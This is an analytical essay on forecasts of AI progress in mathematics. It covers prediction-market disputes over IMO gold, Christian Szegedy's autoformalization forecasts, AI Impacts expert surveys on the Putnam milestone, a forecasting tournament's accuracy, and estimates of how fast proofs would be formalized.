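OpenAI's and Google's models were ineligible for the Manifold market on publicly accessible AI. Its creator, Lovre, explained in February 2025 that a model qualified if outsiders could run it, even just as safety testers, but an internal tool such as AlphaProof did not. He wanted to limit how much information about the problems could reach the model that solved them. On 29 July he resolved the market No, citing MathArena's results.

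A trader objected that two researchers had already reported a gold-level score with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a set of prompts under which a model writes a solution, checks it and refines it, much as *Discover and Prove* does with its error reports. Their abstract gives results for three models:

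| Model | Best of 32 candidate solutions | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% (13 points) | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok 4 | 21.4% (9 points) | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% (16 points) | 5 of 6 problems |

GPT-5's result doesn't support a Yes resolution, because OpenAI released the model after the contest. The other two models were already available. More attempts alone can't explain the pipeline's improvement, because every model in the baseline column scored far below gold even with the best of 32 solutions selected. Scores do depend on the set-up. Grok 4 scored 21.4% here and 11.9% in the July figure on the same six problems.

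Lovre rejected the work because the researchers had given the model hints. A trader commenting on the other public-model market, on Manifold, found the admission in a footnote on the paper's second page, which mentioned small hints for problems 1 and 2. Without those two problems, the pipeline would have three complete solutions, or 21 points. The abstract of the later version, which covers three models, doesn't mention hints, and it is unconfirmed whether all three models solved five problems without them.

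His broader objection applies even if the hints are gone. A model released before the contest can't have trained on the solutions, but the people who write its prompts in late July can read them and may, perhaps without noticing, keep the prompts that lead toward the right approach. Lovre joked that any model would solve all six problems if the prompt included the solutions and asked the model to repeat them.

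In a statement that *google and openai get 2025 imo gold* appears to quote, the team defended its prompts as very general and said they would work with other models. The results for Grok 4 and GPT-5 support the claim that the prompts work with other models. They are weaker evidence that the prompts are general, because all three models attempted the same six problems, and a prompt that suited those problems could help any of them.

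Lovre's decision to resolve his market No was reasonable but too quick. The literal wording might have justified a Yes, because the question was whether members of the public could use an accessible model to produce gold-winning solutions "once the problems are posted online", and two outsiders had arguably done so. But Lovre had explained his purpose in February, long before anyone knew which side it would favour, and he had wanted to exclude exactly this kind of pipeline, built after the solutions were public. Still, he had promised to seek the community's view in complicated cases, and the trader who raised the paper asked him to allow more time for people to try clever prompts with older models, which was a fair request less than two weeks after the exam.

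He also offered to refund every Yes bettor twice what they would have won if someone proved him wrong by finding a prompting strategy that won gold on the 2025 problems and then, unchanged and with the same models, reached gold or nearly gold on the 2026 problems. This is a good test because neither the models nor the prompts could contain anything about the 2026 problems. The gold cutoff was also lower in 2026. Whether anyone has tried it is unconfirmed.

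The other public-model market had looser rules, which allowed a model to "demonstrate equivalent performance" after the problems were out. Traders disagreed about what counted as a model, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was public before the contest but the pipeline around it was not. One trader, who admitted having a stake in the answer, argued that this much scaffolding should disqualify the result unless the researchers had announced it beforehand. The price on Manifold was 12% before the contest and 5% during this debate, so traders mostly expected the stricter reading to win.

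### The questions still open in 2026

Polymarket opened its 2026 market on 12 November 2025 without changing the wording that had caused the trouble. At the time, the 2025 market was nearing its end with Yes almost worthless, so traders could see how that wording had worked out, but they still paid high prices for Yes in the new market. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* lists trades at 60 to 72 cents in May 2026 and showed 82 cents by June.

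In July, AI systems earned perfect scores, graded by IMO organisers. By 23 August the Polymarket price had dropped to between 15% and 22%. The 82-cent price was reasonable as a forecast of a gold-level score, which proved correct, but it made little sense as a forecast that the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize would declare a winner. In June, a separate Polymarket question on whether an AI would win the $5 million AIMO Prize before August was priced near zero, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. The five-month difference in deadlines can explain some of the gap between the two prices, but probably not most of it.

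Very little money was behind these prices. By June only 99 people had traded on the 2026 market, for about $6,000 in total. In May someone spent $20 on Yes shares, most of which cost 71 cents each, but the last few cost 83 cents. A price that moves 12 cents on such a small order may reflect the opinions of two or three people.

The open-source question on Metaculus had a larger group of forecasters and a longer history. *google and openai get 2025 imo gold* reproduces a list of median dates for AI gold, which probably comes from this question:

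| Date of forecast | Median year for gold |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 |
| July 2022 | 2029 |
| July 2023 | 2028 |
| July 2024 | 2026 |

The median date became 14 years earlier between the first two forecasts. The list gives 2025 as the actual result, but that was premature if the figures come from this question, since neither winning model was open-source. In October 2025 the median of the 296 forecasters was 15 August 2026, about a month after the next olympiad, so they apparently gave an open system a roughly even chance of reaching gold by then. Candidates include the DeepSeek model in Cline's test and, if Xiaohongshu keeps its promise to release it, dots-note-3.0. It is unconfirmed whether Metaculus has accepted either system, or any other, as the answer.

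## Christian Szegedy's forecast of a superhuman AI mathematician

Christian Szegedy, then an AI researcher at Google, made his forecast before any of these markets opened. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he expected machines to surpass humans in general reasoning "in the next decade", and thought the best way to get there was to create a "super-human mathematician" first. In 2026 he predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics by the end of that year.

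Szegedy's method was autoformalization, in which an AI reads mathematics written for people and rewrites it as code that a proof assistant can check. The word can mean translating only the statement of a theorem, but Szegedy used it for translating the statement and proof together. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, also uses it this way and calls translating the statement alone "auto-translation" in *Discussion*, a thread that Huschenbeth opened in 2026 on the Lean community's chat site.

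### Why Szegedy wanted to start from the literature

Szegedy hoped that AlphaZero's mix of search and neural networks would work for proofs too, but he listed several ways mathematics is harder than Go. A Go program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so its training gets harder as it improves, but a theorem prover has no equivalent source of suitable theorems. A prover can also use any known theorem at any step, so its possible moves are practically unlimited, and a failed attempt gives little indication of how close it came to a proof.

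Szegedy wanted a prover to practise on theorems from human mathematics rather than invent its own. He objected that nobody knows how to define an interesting theorem so that a program can look for one, and that people might not understand the mathematics such a system developed. But only a tiny part of human mathematics exists in formal language, and people formalize slowly. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took more than 20 person-years.

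Szegedy already had results for the proving half of the plan. In the conference talk *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, Szegedy (2020) gave success rates for DeepHOL, a Google prover, on a library of formal theorems. DeepHOL proved 50% of them after learning to imitate human proofs, 56% after learning only from its own attempts, and 60% with both. The 56% suggests that a prover can learn without human proofs. But people still had to supply the theorems, and Szegedy admitted that most proofs found by such systems were fairly short.

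### The loop step by step

In the simplest version of the plan, a translator and a prover train each other:

1. The translator reads a statement in a paper and writes several candidate versions in formal language.
2. The prover tries to prove or refute each candidate.
3. The system keeps a candidate that is true but not trivially true, and pairs it with the original text.
4. The translator trains on the new pair and the prover on the new proof, and the cycle starts again.

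A stronger prover can fill larger gaps in papers' arguments, and a better translator gives the prover more theorems to practise on. Szegedy therefore thought that building one system for both tasks would be easier than building one for either task alone.

Suppose the text is "the square of an odd number is odd", and a weak translator offers three candidates:

- If n is odd, then n × n is odd.
- If n is odd, then n × n is even.
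- If 2n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, then n × n is odd.

The prover proves the first candidate and refutes the second with n = 1. It also proves the third, which has the same impossible condition as the mistyped Lean statement described earlier. If the system keeps the third candidate, the translator will train on a mistake. Whether it does depends on the words "not trivially true" in step 3, which Szegedy conceded were "a bit fuzzy".

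He didn't expect this simple version to work, because mathematical prose depends heavily on context. A paper may rely on a textbook's definitions, use one word in two slightly different senses, or contain errors that any human reader would correct. He proposed that the translator produce only an approximation, called an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a statement's meaning, so that similar statements have similar lists. One network turns each formal statement s into an embedding e(s). A second network takes a picture p of a printed statement and predicts a(p), the embedding of its correct formal version.

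The system then explores by deriving new theorems from ones it has already proved, while a third network chooses steps likely to bring e(s) close to some a(p). When a new theorem is close enough and not trivial, the system treats it as the translation of p and trains the second network on the pair. If the exploration misses its target, the system can still learn from the attempt by treating the theorem it reached as the goal.

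Every candidate statement in this design is true because the system derived it from theorems, but it can still differ from the statement in the paper.

### Objections and replies

The loop needs an initial translator, but Szegedy knew of only a few hundred matched pairs of informal and formal statements, from a book on the Kepler conjecture, and these were far too few to train one. He suggested starting with a crude dictionary of fewer than a thousand formal terms. The next stage could use cycle-consistency, which needs no matched pairs. A system translates a sentence into formal language and back, and training penalises any difference from the original. He called it highly uncertain how much data the loop would need before it could sustain itself, and he worried that it might stall, or master one field of mathematics and fail to move to the next.

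Large language models removed much of the first difficulty. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, which Szegedy co-wrote with Wu, Jiang and others, reported that these models could translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly. That is a reasonable starting point for a loop that tries several candidates per statement, but about three in four translations contained errors, so the system would need a good way to filter them.

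Szegedy suggested that the filter could reject a candidate if the prover didn't need the earlier results that the paper relied on, or if the statement was unusually long. The system could also translate the candidate back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original text. He described filtering as one of the weakest points of his proposal. If the filter let too many errors through, the translator would learn from them and get steadily worse.

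Szegedy later gave a more philosophical reply to the problem of wrong translations, arguing, as Kontorovich reports in Huschenbeth's thread, that the long-term success of the theory shows whether its definitions are right. If a formal definition is wrong, sooner or later a theorem that mathematicians expect to be true will be unprovable, or an absurd one will be provable. In the example above, the prover could also show that every such n equals 7, and somebody would notice the error.

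This is convincing for definitions that thousands of theorems use. It is much weaker for a new theorem, such as a claimed solution to an open problem, because nothing depends on it yet. In slides on an American research programme, Topos Institute (2026) still listed "Is the formalization the same?" as the first of four challenges, and noted that people had checked or corrected the translations behind the progress of 2025.

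Other critics thought that proving theorems was the wrong target. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, asked in Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* which humans Szegedy had in mind. If the standard is a Fields Medal, nearly all human mathematicians fail it too. Harris also relayed a challenge from his colleague Jean-Michel Kantor, who doubted that a computer could come up with the idea of the Poincaré conjecture, a question about three-dimensional shapes that took about a century to answer. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, gives the example of one of his own theorems. As soon as he thought of it, he knew that it was true and that the proof would be straightforward.

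Szegedy had partly accepted Kantor's point in 2019, when he expected mathematicians to move from solving puzzles to asking interesting questions and guiding the system. Kantor's challenge is therefore a good objection to the claim that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning, but a poor objection to the narrower claim that they would solve problems better than people.

### How the date moved

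The published paper was more cautious than the draft. Szegedy had written in the draft that he expected machines to "surpass" humans in general reasoning, but in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020) he expected them to "rival" humans. Warrick Macmillan, a master's student, quoted the published sentence in *Agda and machine learning* (2020), a mailing-list discussion. Szegedy also concluded in the draft that autoformalization "enables" a human-level mathematical reasoning engine in the next decade. In the published sentence that Harris quotes, he wrote that it "could enable" one, a claim that hardly any outcome could refute.

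The most specific prediction comes from a news feature that a forum user, nymnympseudonym, reposted. It reports that Szegedy expected AI to reach "superhuman intelligence" in mathematics "this year", which the feature explains as the ability to solve problems that humans can't. The original outlet and exact date are unconfirmed, but the feature calls the 2025 olympiad "last July" and mentions a result from January, so it dates from the first half of 2026.

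| Statement | What he expected | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, July 2019 | Machines that surpass humans in general reasoning, starting with mathematics | Mid-2029 |
| Published paper, July 2020 | Machines that rival humans in general reasoning | None ("in the coming years") |
| Published paper, July 2020 | Perhaps a human-level engine for mathematical reasoning | Mid-2030 |
| News feature, first half of 2026 | Superhuman intelligence in mathematics | End of 2026 |

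His deadline for a superhuman mathematician therefore moved about two and a half years closer between 2019 and 2026. According to the feature, the prediction had not come true "so far", but at least five months of the year remained. Szegedy attached no probability to any of these statements, so they cannot be scored in bits. It is unconfirmed whether he staked money on a date or whether anyone offered to bet against him.

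He also had a commercial interest by then. In 2025 he was chief scientist at Morph Labs, and the 2026 feature describes him as working for Math, Inc., which makes the autoformalization program Gauss. In the same feature he predicted that the problem-solving side of mathematics would "basically vanish" as a human job.

### What counts as superhuman

Szegedy's "problems that humans can't" solve is one of several standards that people have proposed. They differ a great deal in difficulty:

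- An, in *Forward looking*, predicted that by the end of 2026 AI systems would write and check research-level proofs better than the median professional mathematician.
- Buzzard told Live Science that mathematics had not yet had its equivalent of Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov. For him, that moment would be a computer's proof of a theorem that no human can prove.
- Manifold's *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems* asks whether a public AI system is likelier than a human to settle a typical open conjecture in the same amount of time. A copy of the page showed an 18% chance of this by the end of 2030, with very little play money behind it.
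- Manifold's *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* asks whether a person with the AI's abilities would be the greatest mathematician of all time. It counts only problem-solving and ignores the choice of questions.
- The mathematician Daniel Litt's market, Manifold's *AI outperforms humans in all mathematical research areas by 2028?*, also requires the AI to be better at creating definitions and making conjectures.

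On a loose reading, AI met Szegedy's standard in July 2026, when a model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The counterexample is a formula that sends three different points to the same place, which the conjecture rules out. Buzzard, interviewed in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), thought the result showed that language models might eventually become the "supermathematician" that Szegedy had described.

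But the loose reading is too easy to satisfy. Szegedy's draft mentions an earlier case, the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which no human had solved. A program for logic puzzles settled it in 2016 with a 200-terabyte proof. If one such problem is enough, computers were superhuman before Szegedy made his forecast. Requiring a problem that humans "can't" solve doesn't help much, because nobody can show that people would never have found the Jacobian counterexample.

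A better standard in the draft is whether an AI can learn to reason as well as the best humans in most established fields of mathematics. Evidence from the summer of 2026 mostly suggests that AI had not met this standard. Buzzard said in July that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to cover gaps with plausible filler, and he called the questions that machines generate "abysmal". In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", but accepted that some of their results were at the level of PhD researchers.

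Judgements about AI's progress in mathematics go out of date quickly. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) found no single result to be a "world-beating breakthrough", but the Jacobian counterexample followed three months later. As of October 2026, Szegedy's forecast has come true in the loose sense but remains unproven in the strict sense, with less than three months left before its deadline.

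### Whether autoformalization was the route

Szegedy expected autoformalization to come first, with human or superhuman problem-solving very soon afterwards. In the best-known results, problem-solving came first. OpenAI's and Google's models reached olympiad gold in 2025 with proofs written in prose. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports that in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, a public general-purpose model, returned a proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a 50-year-old question about networks, after about an hour. A language model found the Jacobian counterexample before it was confirmed in Lean.

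AlphaProof came closer to Szegedy's plan because it practised on problems that Gemini had translated into Lean. But Google DeepMind's published training process does not use the prover's results to train the translator. This also avoids the failure Szegedy feared most, in which the translator learns from mistranslations.

Several of his engineering predictions were wrong. He called direct translation into formal language brittle and unlikely to work, yet AlphaProof's training relied on it. He thought a system should read pictures of pages because text would be harder to work with. He favoured HOL Light and related proof assistants over Lean, which had no large library in 2019, although he also expected the choice to make little difference. But his 2020 talk recommended training large models on all available mathematics, formal and informal, without labelled examples, and broadly this approach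 became an important part of developers' later work.

He kept to his main argument after the prose models won gold. TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), an interview from that September, contrasts the error-prone informal reasoning of language models with machine-verifiable formal reasoning. Others had taken a similar position. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) called the formal approach "indispensable" for taking AI in mathematics to the next level. In *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*, the journalist Margaret Harris (2025) reported that the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora expected proof assistants to replace the people who label correct answers during training.

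"Indispensable" was too strong for olympiad gold and for the first open problems, unless Lean had an undisclosed role in training, but it may still be right for harder work. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argues that a fixed collection of human solutions cannot take an AI past human ability, because going further requires verifying solutions that people could not have produced. In May 2026 Nature reported that current models could write proofs of three or four pages at most, though models inside Google already did better. An expert can check four pages in an afternoon, but if models start to write hundreds of pages, with the plausible filler that Buzzard described, mathematicians will have a much stronger reason to insist on a formal version.

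## Expert surveys and forecasting panels on the Putnam and the olympiad

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked thousands of AI researchers for forecasts, including when an AI will match the best students in the Putnam competition. In 2023 their combined forecast gave this at least an even chance of happening by 2033. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a smaller panel about the olympiad, and the panel thought an AI was very unlikely to win gold by July 2025.

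### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, each time inviting people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. A table in its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each round and the date by which they gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of existing. The term refers to machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

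| Round | Researchers invited | Respondents | 50% date, high-level machine intelligence | 50% date, Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 2061 | Unconfirmed |
| June–August 2022 | Half the authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 2060 | Probably the mid-2030s at the latest |
| October 2023 | Authors at five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 2047 | 2033 at the latest |
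| December 2024 | Authors at the same five conferences and journal | 1,580 | 2042 | Unconfirmed |

The forecasts in AI Impacts' December 2024 round predate the olympiad golds of 2025 and the perfect scores of 2026, although AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

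The survey probably underrepresents the people who build the strongest systems. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences in question. In the 2023 round, people working in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The survey is therefore good evidence of what published AI researchers think, but weaker evidence of what the developers of AlphaProof or OpenAI's olympiad model thought.

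### What the Putnam question required

For the Putnam milestone in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) require an AI to "perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition". They add in the question that the contest's problems have known solutions but are difficult for the best young mathematicians.

Respondents had to say when the milestone would be feasible, which Grace and colleagues defined as when a lab with ample resources could achieve it within a year if it chose to. No lab has to enter the contest, and the milestone can be met up to a year before anyone demonstrates it. The question doesn't mention Lean, time limits, computing power or who marks the answers, so it is much looser than the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge.

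It is also unclear whether "the best human entrants" means the top scorer or the five Putnam Fellows. AI Impacts' short label for the milestone, "Win Putnam Math Competition", suggests the top scorer.

### How 250 answers become one date

AI Impacts kept its 2023 survey short by asking each person about only four of the 39 tasks, which gave about 250 answers per task. Each answer was three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 8 and 90% within 25. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three pairs. They then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

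That year can differ from the middle respondent's answer. Suppose three researchers think an event has a 50% chance of happening within 5, 10 and 60 years, and all three use the simplest gamma curve, in which the event has the same chance of happening each year if it hasn't happened already. The probabilities that it happens by year 12 are then 81%, 56% and 13%. These average 50%, so the combined date is 12 years away, compared with the middle researcher's answer of 10 years and a mean answer of 25.

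Averaging also spreads out the forecast. The combined curve in this example reaches 75% in year 36, while a single researcher with a 12-year date and the same type of curve would reach it in year 24. A wide combined forecast can therefore mean that each person is very unsure, or that each is fairly confident but they disagree.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and averaging them both require judgement. Using the median of the three curves in each year instead of the average would put the date in the example 10 years away instead of 12.

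The combined date is also always in the future, because every curve starts on the day of the survey. AI Impacts kept its 2016 tasks in later rounds whether or not AI could already do them. The 2023 survey still asked about writing readable Python code for simple algorithms such as sorting a list, which chatbots could arguably do by then. If AI Impacts asks about the Putnam again, the combined date will be in the future even if AI can already do the task.

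### How the question format changes the date

Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that the task would be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

People forecast later dates when they are given fixed years and asked for probabilities than when they are given fixed probabilities and asked for years. In 2023, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

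Fixed-year questions are especially awkward for a milestone that may be close, because the earliest date they offer is ten years away. Two researchers might both give the Putnam milestone a 90% chance of being feasible within 10 years, but for 20 years one says 99% and the other 99.9%. The gamma curves through these answers reach 50% after about 3 years for the first researcher and 5.5 for the second, so rounding 99.9% to 99% would make a researcher's median forecast about two and a half years earlier.

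Wording can matter even more than format. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds very similar to every task. In the December 2024 round, the 50% dates were 2098 for occupations and 2042 for tasks. Grace and colleagues acknowledged in the 2023 paper that such effects are evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They also wrote that, as far as they knew, AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting.

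### The dates for the Putnam and for publishable theorems

Grace and colleagues plot the Putnam date from the 2023 survey on a chart without stating the year. But they list the six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years, and the Putnam isn't one of them, so the combined date was 2033 at the latest. The journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, charts the Putnam dates from both the 2022 and 2023 surveys on an axis marked from 2025 to 2035.

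ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, but the Putnam forecast did not clearly change. With the most extreme answers excluded, the 50% date among respondents given fixed probabilities was on average 2.9 years closer in 2023. The confidence interval runs from 4.9 years further away to 10.8 years closer, so the change could easily be due to chance.

The width of that interval suggests how much respondents disagreed. The Putnam and proving publishable theorems had the widest intervals of the 32 tasks that AI Impacts compared across the two rounds. The Putnam interval is almost 16 years wide, compared with less than 3 for beating the best players of the video game StarCraft II. The exact spread of the Putnam answers is unconfirmed.

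The evidence on how opinions had changed since 2016 is mixed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that went back to people from the 2016 round. Its respondents expected many milestones sooner than AI researchers had in 2016. But Grace and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 tasks they compared had later forecast dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. Different people answered in each round, so the later dates don't show that individuals changed their minds.

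The harder mathematical milestone is for an AI to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today". The AI must also come up with the theorems itself. In 2023 the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2045, almost the same date as in 2022.

By October 2026, AI had met parts of this description. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture solved a famous open problem, but people had posed that problem long before. Buzzard's low opinion of machine-generated questions is a good reason to think that the full milestone remained unmet. Still, the researchers seem to have put too much time between the two milestones. They forecast a gap of at least 12 years, but the Jacobian result came one year after the first olympiad golds.

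### Whether AI has matched the best Putnam students

A Lean prover that earns credit only for complete solutions scores a multiple of 10 on the Putnam. With the student scores that the MAA published, this gives clear targets:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top student score | 90 | 110 |
| Fifth-place score | 80 | 99 |
| Complete solutions needed to match the top student | 9 | 11 |
| Complete solutions needed to match fifth place | 8 | 10 |

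In December 2025, Axiom ran AxiomProver, which writes its proofs in Lean, on that year's Putnam problems. The number it solved within the students' six hours is unconfirmed, as are AI scores on the 2024 Putnam. When a system attempts an old Putnam, the solutions may be in its training data, since Kedlaya posts them within days of the contest.

The perfect olympiad scores of July 2026 are stronger evidence. Putnam problems require university mathematics such as linear algebra, but this should be a smaller obstacle for a language model trained on many textbooks than for a school student. A lab whose model had a perfect olympiad score could very probably get 11 of 12 Putnam problems right with up to a year of further work, which is all the survey's definition of "feasible" requires.

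The milestone was therefore very probably met by July 2026. It may have been met up to a year earlier, because a task counts as feasible once a lab could do it within a year. The low success rate of *Discover and Prove* on old Putnam problems is little reason for doubt, because it is an open system and the survey question is about the best-resourced labs.

If the milestone was met between July 2025 and July 2026, the 2023 forecast was at most about eight years too late. That isn't a serious failure for a forecast of when the probability would reach 50%. A better test would be the probability of feasibility by 2026 on the combined curve, but that number is unconfirmed.

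### The 2022 tournament on olympiad gold

AI Impacts estimated that its 2023 survey would take most people about 16 minutes, so respondents can't have spent long on the Putnam question. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took much longer. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded participants for accuracy and for explanations that helped others improve their forecasts.

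In one question, the two groups forecast the year an AI would win IMO gold. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reports the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome, gold-level performance in July 2025. It does the same for three language-model benchmarks, MATH (competition problems with short answers), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension).

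| Outcome | Superforecasters | Surprise | Domain experts | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO gold | 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 3.4 bits | 21.4% | 2.2 bits |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 3.8 bits | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 2.3 bits | 43.5% | 1.2 bits |

The experts' 8.6% forecast for gold was almost the same as the 8% Christiano had published that February. The superforecasters scored worse than the 4.6 bits Christiano would have scored with his original estimate of 4%. Both groups' median years for gold must have been later than 2025, but the exact years are unconfirmed.

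Over all four outcomes, the superforecasters' surprise adds up to 15 bits and the experts' to 9. The outcomes were not independent, because language models improved faster than either group expected, which raised all the scores. The four results are therefore closer to one observation than to four. With independent outcomes, the difference of 6 bits would mean that someone who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts about 64 times as much on AI benchmarks, but these results support a much smaller change in trust.

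### Why the superforecasters did no worse overall

The institute's accuracy study, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance.

The superforecasters expected slower change than the experts in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology, which helped them catch up. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. The experts forecast that green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The experts also forecast that machines would capture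 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found that individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The first rule did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly, but it would have been useless for forecasting olympiad gold. The second would have been hard to apply in 2022, when, as Christiano had found, there was almost no trend in olympiad results to extend.

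On average, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But taking the median only cancels errors that point in different directions. If nearly everyone on a panel underestimates AI, the median forecast will too, however many people take part.

The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust, but it found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions and their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. This is a reason to be cautious about treating the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky as evidence about takeoff.

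### Forecasts of the MATH benchmark

In 2021, a year before the tournament, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned Hypermind, a forecasting company, to forecast AI scores on several benchmarks, including MATH. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites his 2023 conclusion that progress on benchmarks was significantly faster than forecasters had expected. The yearly forecasts and scores for MATH are unconfirmed.

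*The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. In the tournament, however, the experts gave the actual MATH score more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did. The conflict may be partly due to the meaning of "expert", which can be anyone who has published at an AI conference or a specialist who agrees to spend months on a tournament. This evidence doesn't support a general rule about which group to believe.

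Benchmark forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of a gold medal. A score comes out every year, so forecasters can discover errors early, and there is less room to dispute what counts as success. But MATH tests only short answers, so even someone who had forecast its scores perfectly would have had to guess how soon AI would write proofs.

Alexander Wei, who later led OpenAI's olympiad team, also made a forecast in 2021, but its terms and numbers are unconfirmed, so it can't be checked against the MATH results. When he joined OpenAI, he still thought an AI was unlikely to win olympiad gold in 2025. A survey with more respondents from the leading companies might therefore have been better informed, but it would not necessarily have produced an earlier date.

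## Forecasts of how fast major mathematics would be formalized

Other forecasters asked how soon people or machines would formalize theorems with accepted proofs. In 2014 Josef Urban, a computer scientist who applies machine learning to automated proof, offered two bets with deadlines in the 2030s. In 2024 Buzzard began a five-year project to formalize a large part of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude produced a complete formal proof of the theorem in 11 days.

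### What it costs to formalize a proof

Mathematicians leave out steps that their readers can fill in, and cite other papers for results they don't prove. Formalizing a paper means writing out the missing steps and formalizing every cited result that the library of formalized mathematics lacks. In *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, Shafto gives the example of a theorem whose formal version has 39 definitions and lemmas, while the whole paper has 19. (Patrick Shafto manages a research programme on AI and mathematics at DARPA, the American defence research agency.) Formalizing cited results can take far more work. Hartnett reports in *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* that Buzzard and two colleagues combined more than 3,000 other definitions just to define a perfectoid space, an object from recent geometry.

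Before AI could help much, landmark projects took teams of people a long time. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that Peter Scholze asked Buzzard in about November 2020 whether Lean could check one of his proofs. Volunteers finished the work in July 2022. *Ganesalingam and Gowers on automated theorem proving* mentions that a team verified the 255-page proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem in the proof assistant Coq. The number of person-years each project took is unconfirmed.

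The Kepler conjecture gives a rough estimate of how much work formalization takes. Urban's *AI4REASON* describes a 300-page proof, plus computer calculations, whose formal version has 20,000 theorems, or about 67 per page. The formalization took 20 person-years, or about three and a half person-weeks per page.

Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long (Bailey 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*). At the Kepler rate of 20 person-years per 300 pages, formalizing it would take about 9 person-years. But Wiles relied on a large body of earlier work, and Buzzard speaks of thousands of pages in all. Formalizing 2,000 pages would take about 133 person-years. The Kepler calculations probably make this rate too high, and the libraries have grown since, but the estimate shows why nobody planned to formalize the whole proof by hand in a few years.

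### Urban's bets from 2014

Urban made his bets in Paris in a talk, Urban, in *Inductive and Deductive AI over Large Formal Libraries*, on a slide about "putting money where my mouth is":

- Within 20 years, programs will automatically prove 80% of the main lemmas in two formal libraries, Mizar's and Flyspeck's. (Mizar is an older proof assistant, and Flyspeck is the Kepler project.) The test must use the hardware and library versions of 2014, when programs could prove about 40%.
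- Within 25 years, programs will parse half the main statements in master's-level mathematics textbooks and give them the correct formal meaning.

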